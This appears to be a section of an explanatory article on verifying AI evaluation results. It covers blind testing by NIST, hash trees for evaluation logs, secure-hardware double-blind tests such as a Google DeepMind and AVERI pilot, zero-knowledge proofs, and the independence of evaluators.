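Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessor organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These terms fall short of what Altman promised. The limits matter less for a re-run, which needs the checkpoint, the test and the harness, but reading the messages and talking to employees would help an evaluator look for unreported runs.

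### Blind testing

In a blind test, the owner of the test questions keeps them secret and runs the model on them. NIST announced a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models for testing on datasets they haven't seen, and NIST scores all the models by the same criteria. Researchers can also contribute datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them.

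AITE starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST is accepting only a few outside models at first. It warns that results from so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

Blind testing, like withholding half of a test, can reveal contamination, but it can't show whether the developer's own procedure produces its published score. Readers also have to trust the test's owner to set up the model properly and the developer to submit the version it sells. A developer could submit a specially tuned version instead, much as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena.

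Keeping the questions secret is harder if their owner queries the model through the developer's API, because the developer's servers receive every question in readable form. To limit the harm, SecureBio withholds the solutions to its private tests and reports only overall scores. It also keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do worse on those.

### Hashes that reveal later changes

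Outsiders can check the hash of a whole log only if they have the complete file. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, they can check one question at a time:

1. Before the run, the developer publishes a hash of the configuration file, which covers the snapshot, harness version, settings and question identifiers.
2. After the run, it adds a long random string to the record of each question and hashes the 500 records separately. The random strings stop outsiders from guessing a short record, such as "question 17, wrong", and confirming the guess by hashing it.
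3. It hashes these 500 hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash remains. It prints that hash in the model report.
4. To reveal one record later, it publishes the record, its random string and the nine other hashes needed to recompute the printed one. Nine are enough because pairing nine times can combine up to 2⁹ = 512 records.

The developer could show all 500 records to an institute and 50 to the public, and both could verify that the records came from the log the developer had at launch. This would take almost no effort. The institute could also include the log's hash in its attestation, so that readers know which log it examined.

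The hash doesn't prove that the original log was true. A developer could invent answers before hashing them, or run the test five times and hash only the best log. Publishing the configuration hash before the run does stop the developer from changing the settings after seeing the score and claiming to have planned them all along.

### A private test on a private model

Secure hardware is meant for a different case, where the evaluator won't reveal its questions and the developer won't hand over its model. The hardware encrypts the memory where the test runs, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor can also sign a report containing a hash of the code and configuration loaded at startup. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier first sends a fresh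 random number, which the processor includes in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running benchmarks inside secure hardware. The auditor and the developer load the model, the questions and the test code into it, run the test, and publish the signed result in a public registry. Users could then check that they are using the model that passed the audit. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

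In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a proprietary model, which it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of its kind. Its main partner in this test was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Google and AVERI approved the code that would run, and used the hardware's signed report to verify it.
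2. AVERI's encrypted questions and the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered the secure machine. The questions came from an unused part of AILuminate, a safety test.
3. The model answered inside the machine. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.
4. AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

Each side's code can contain trade secrets too. The design lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts can call only approved functions with no network access. An evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read and still know that the code won't leak the questions. The pilot didn't fully achieve this, because AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that it could neither inspect nor restrict.

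The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. The pilot's technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and says legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. An earlier demonstration in 2024, by the software non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute, took just over a minute but used the small model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

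The 2026 pilot showed that the method can work on a commercial model, but Google and AVERI didn't publish a score for Gemini. If they had, readers would have had to trust AVERI's grading, the chip makers and, to some extent, Google, whose services sign and verify the hardware's report. An unrelated cloud company could sign and verify the report instead. The largest models are harder to test this way because they need many chips, and encrypted clusters are still the project's next milestone. Agents would need their whole test environment inside the secure machine, and a test that requires internet access would conflict with the rule that keeps the questions from leaking.

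### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to show that a model with secret weights gets a stated score on public questions. In outline:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents it from swapping them later.
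2. It runs the model on the questions, and software turns the calculation into equations that all hold only if every step was correct.
3. The software produces a short proof that the equations hold for the committed weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the questions and the score.

With a cryptographic proof, readers have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not an evaluator or a chip maker. But they still can't tell whether the weights the developer committed to belong to the model that customers use, or whether the developer tried twenty prompts and published a proof of only the best result.

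South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real-world models, but the computation it requires is a serious obstacle for frontier models. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving that a model meets a fairness measure, needs time proportional to the model's size, about as much as proving one inference. Proving a score on the 500-question test would take far longer. At 12,000 tokens per question, the proof has to cover six million tokens, each of which requires a full calculation by the model. If proving one token took a second, which would be very fast for a frontier model, the whole proof would take 69 days on one machine.

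*FairZK*'s proofs also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Anthropic doesn't routinely show that even to METR's embedded team, so it probably wouldn't accept such a proof for Claude.

### Who checks the evaluator?

The developer usually chooses the evaluator and controls its access, so the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. After their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redacting the report. This is better evidence of the problem than general suspicion, but it doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong.

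Business ties with a developer can make an embedded evaluator less independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly, according to the same article. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

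METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, and AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers. But both accept free model access, and METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI depends on their permission. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund for assessments. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested letting companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. That would protect evaluators more than pooled funding alone, because they could no longer lose work by displeasing one developer. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, which will make it harder for them to refuse all scrutiny.

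Evaluators may also find a problem and be unable to publish it. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator needs the developer's consent to include confidential information in its report. Anthropic has three access levels, and METR can publish without permission but SecureBio, at the lowest level, can't, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Even if SecureBio controls every word of its analysis, Anthropic can keep readers from seeing it. Anthropic says it reserves approval rights for new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That could justify correcting technical errors, but it's a poor reason to block a confirmed score, such as an average of 79% over five runs with the same settings, which reveals no trade secret.

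The public can't repeat the evaluator's re-run, but a second evaluator can if the developer gives it the same access. Two organisations with different funders are less likely to make the same mistake or face the same pressure. A regulator could also test an evaluator directly by changing 20 grades in a copy of a log, giving the evaluator the copy without saying which grades it had changed, and publishing how many the evaluator found.
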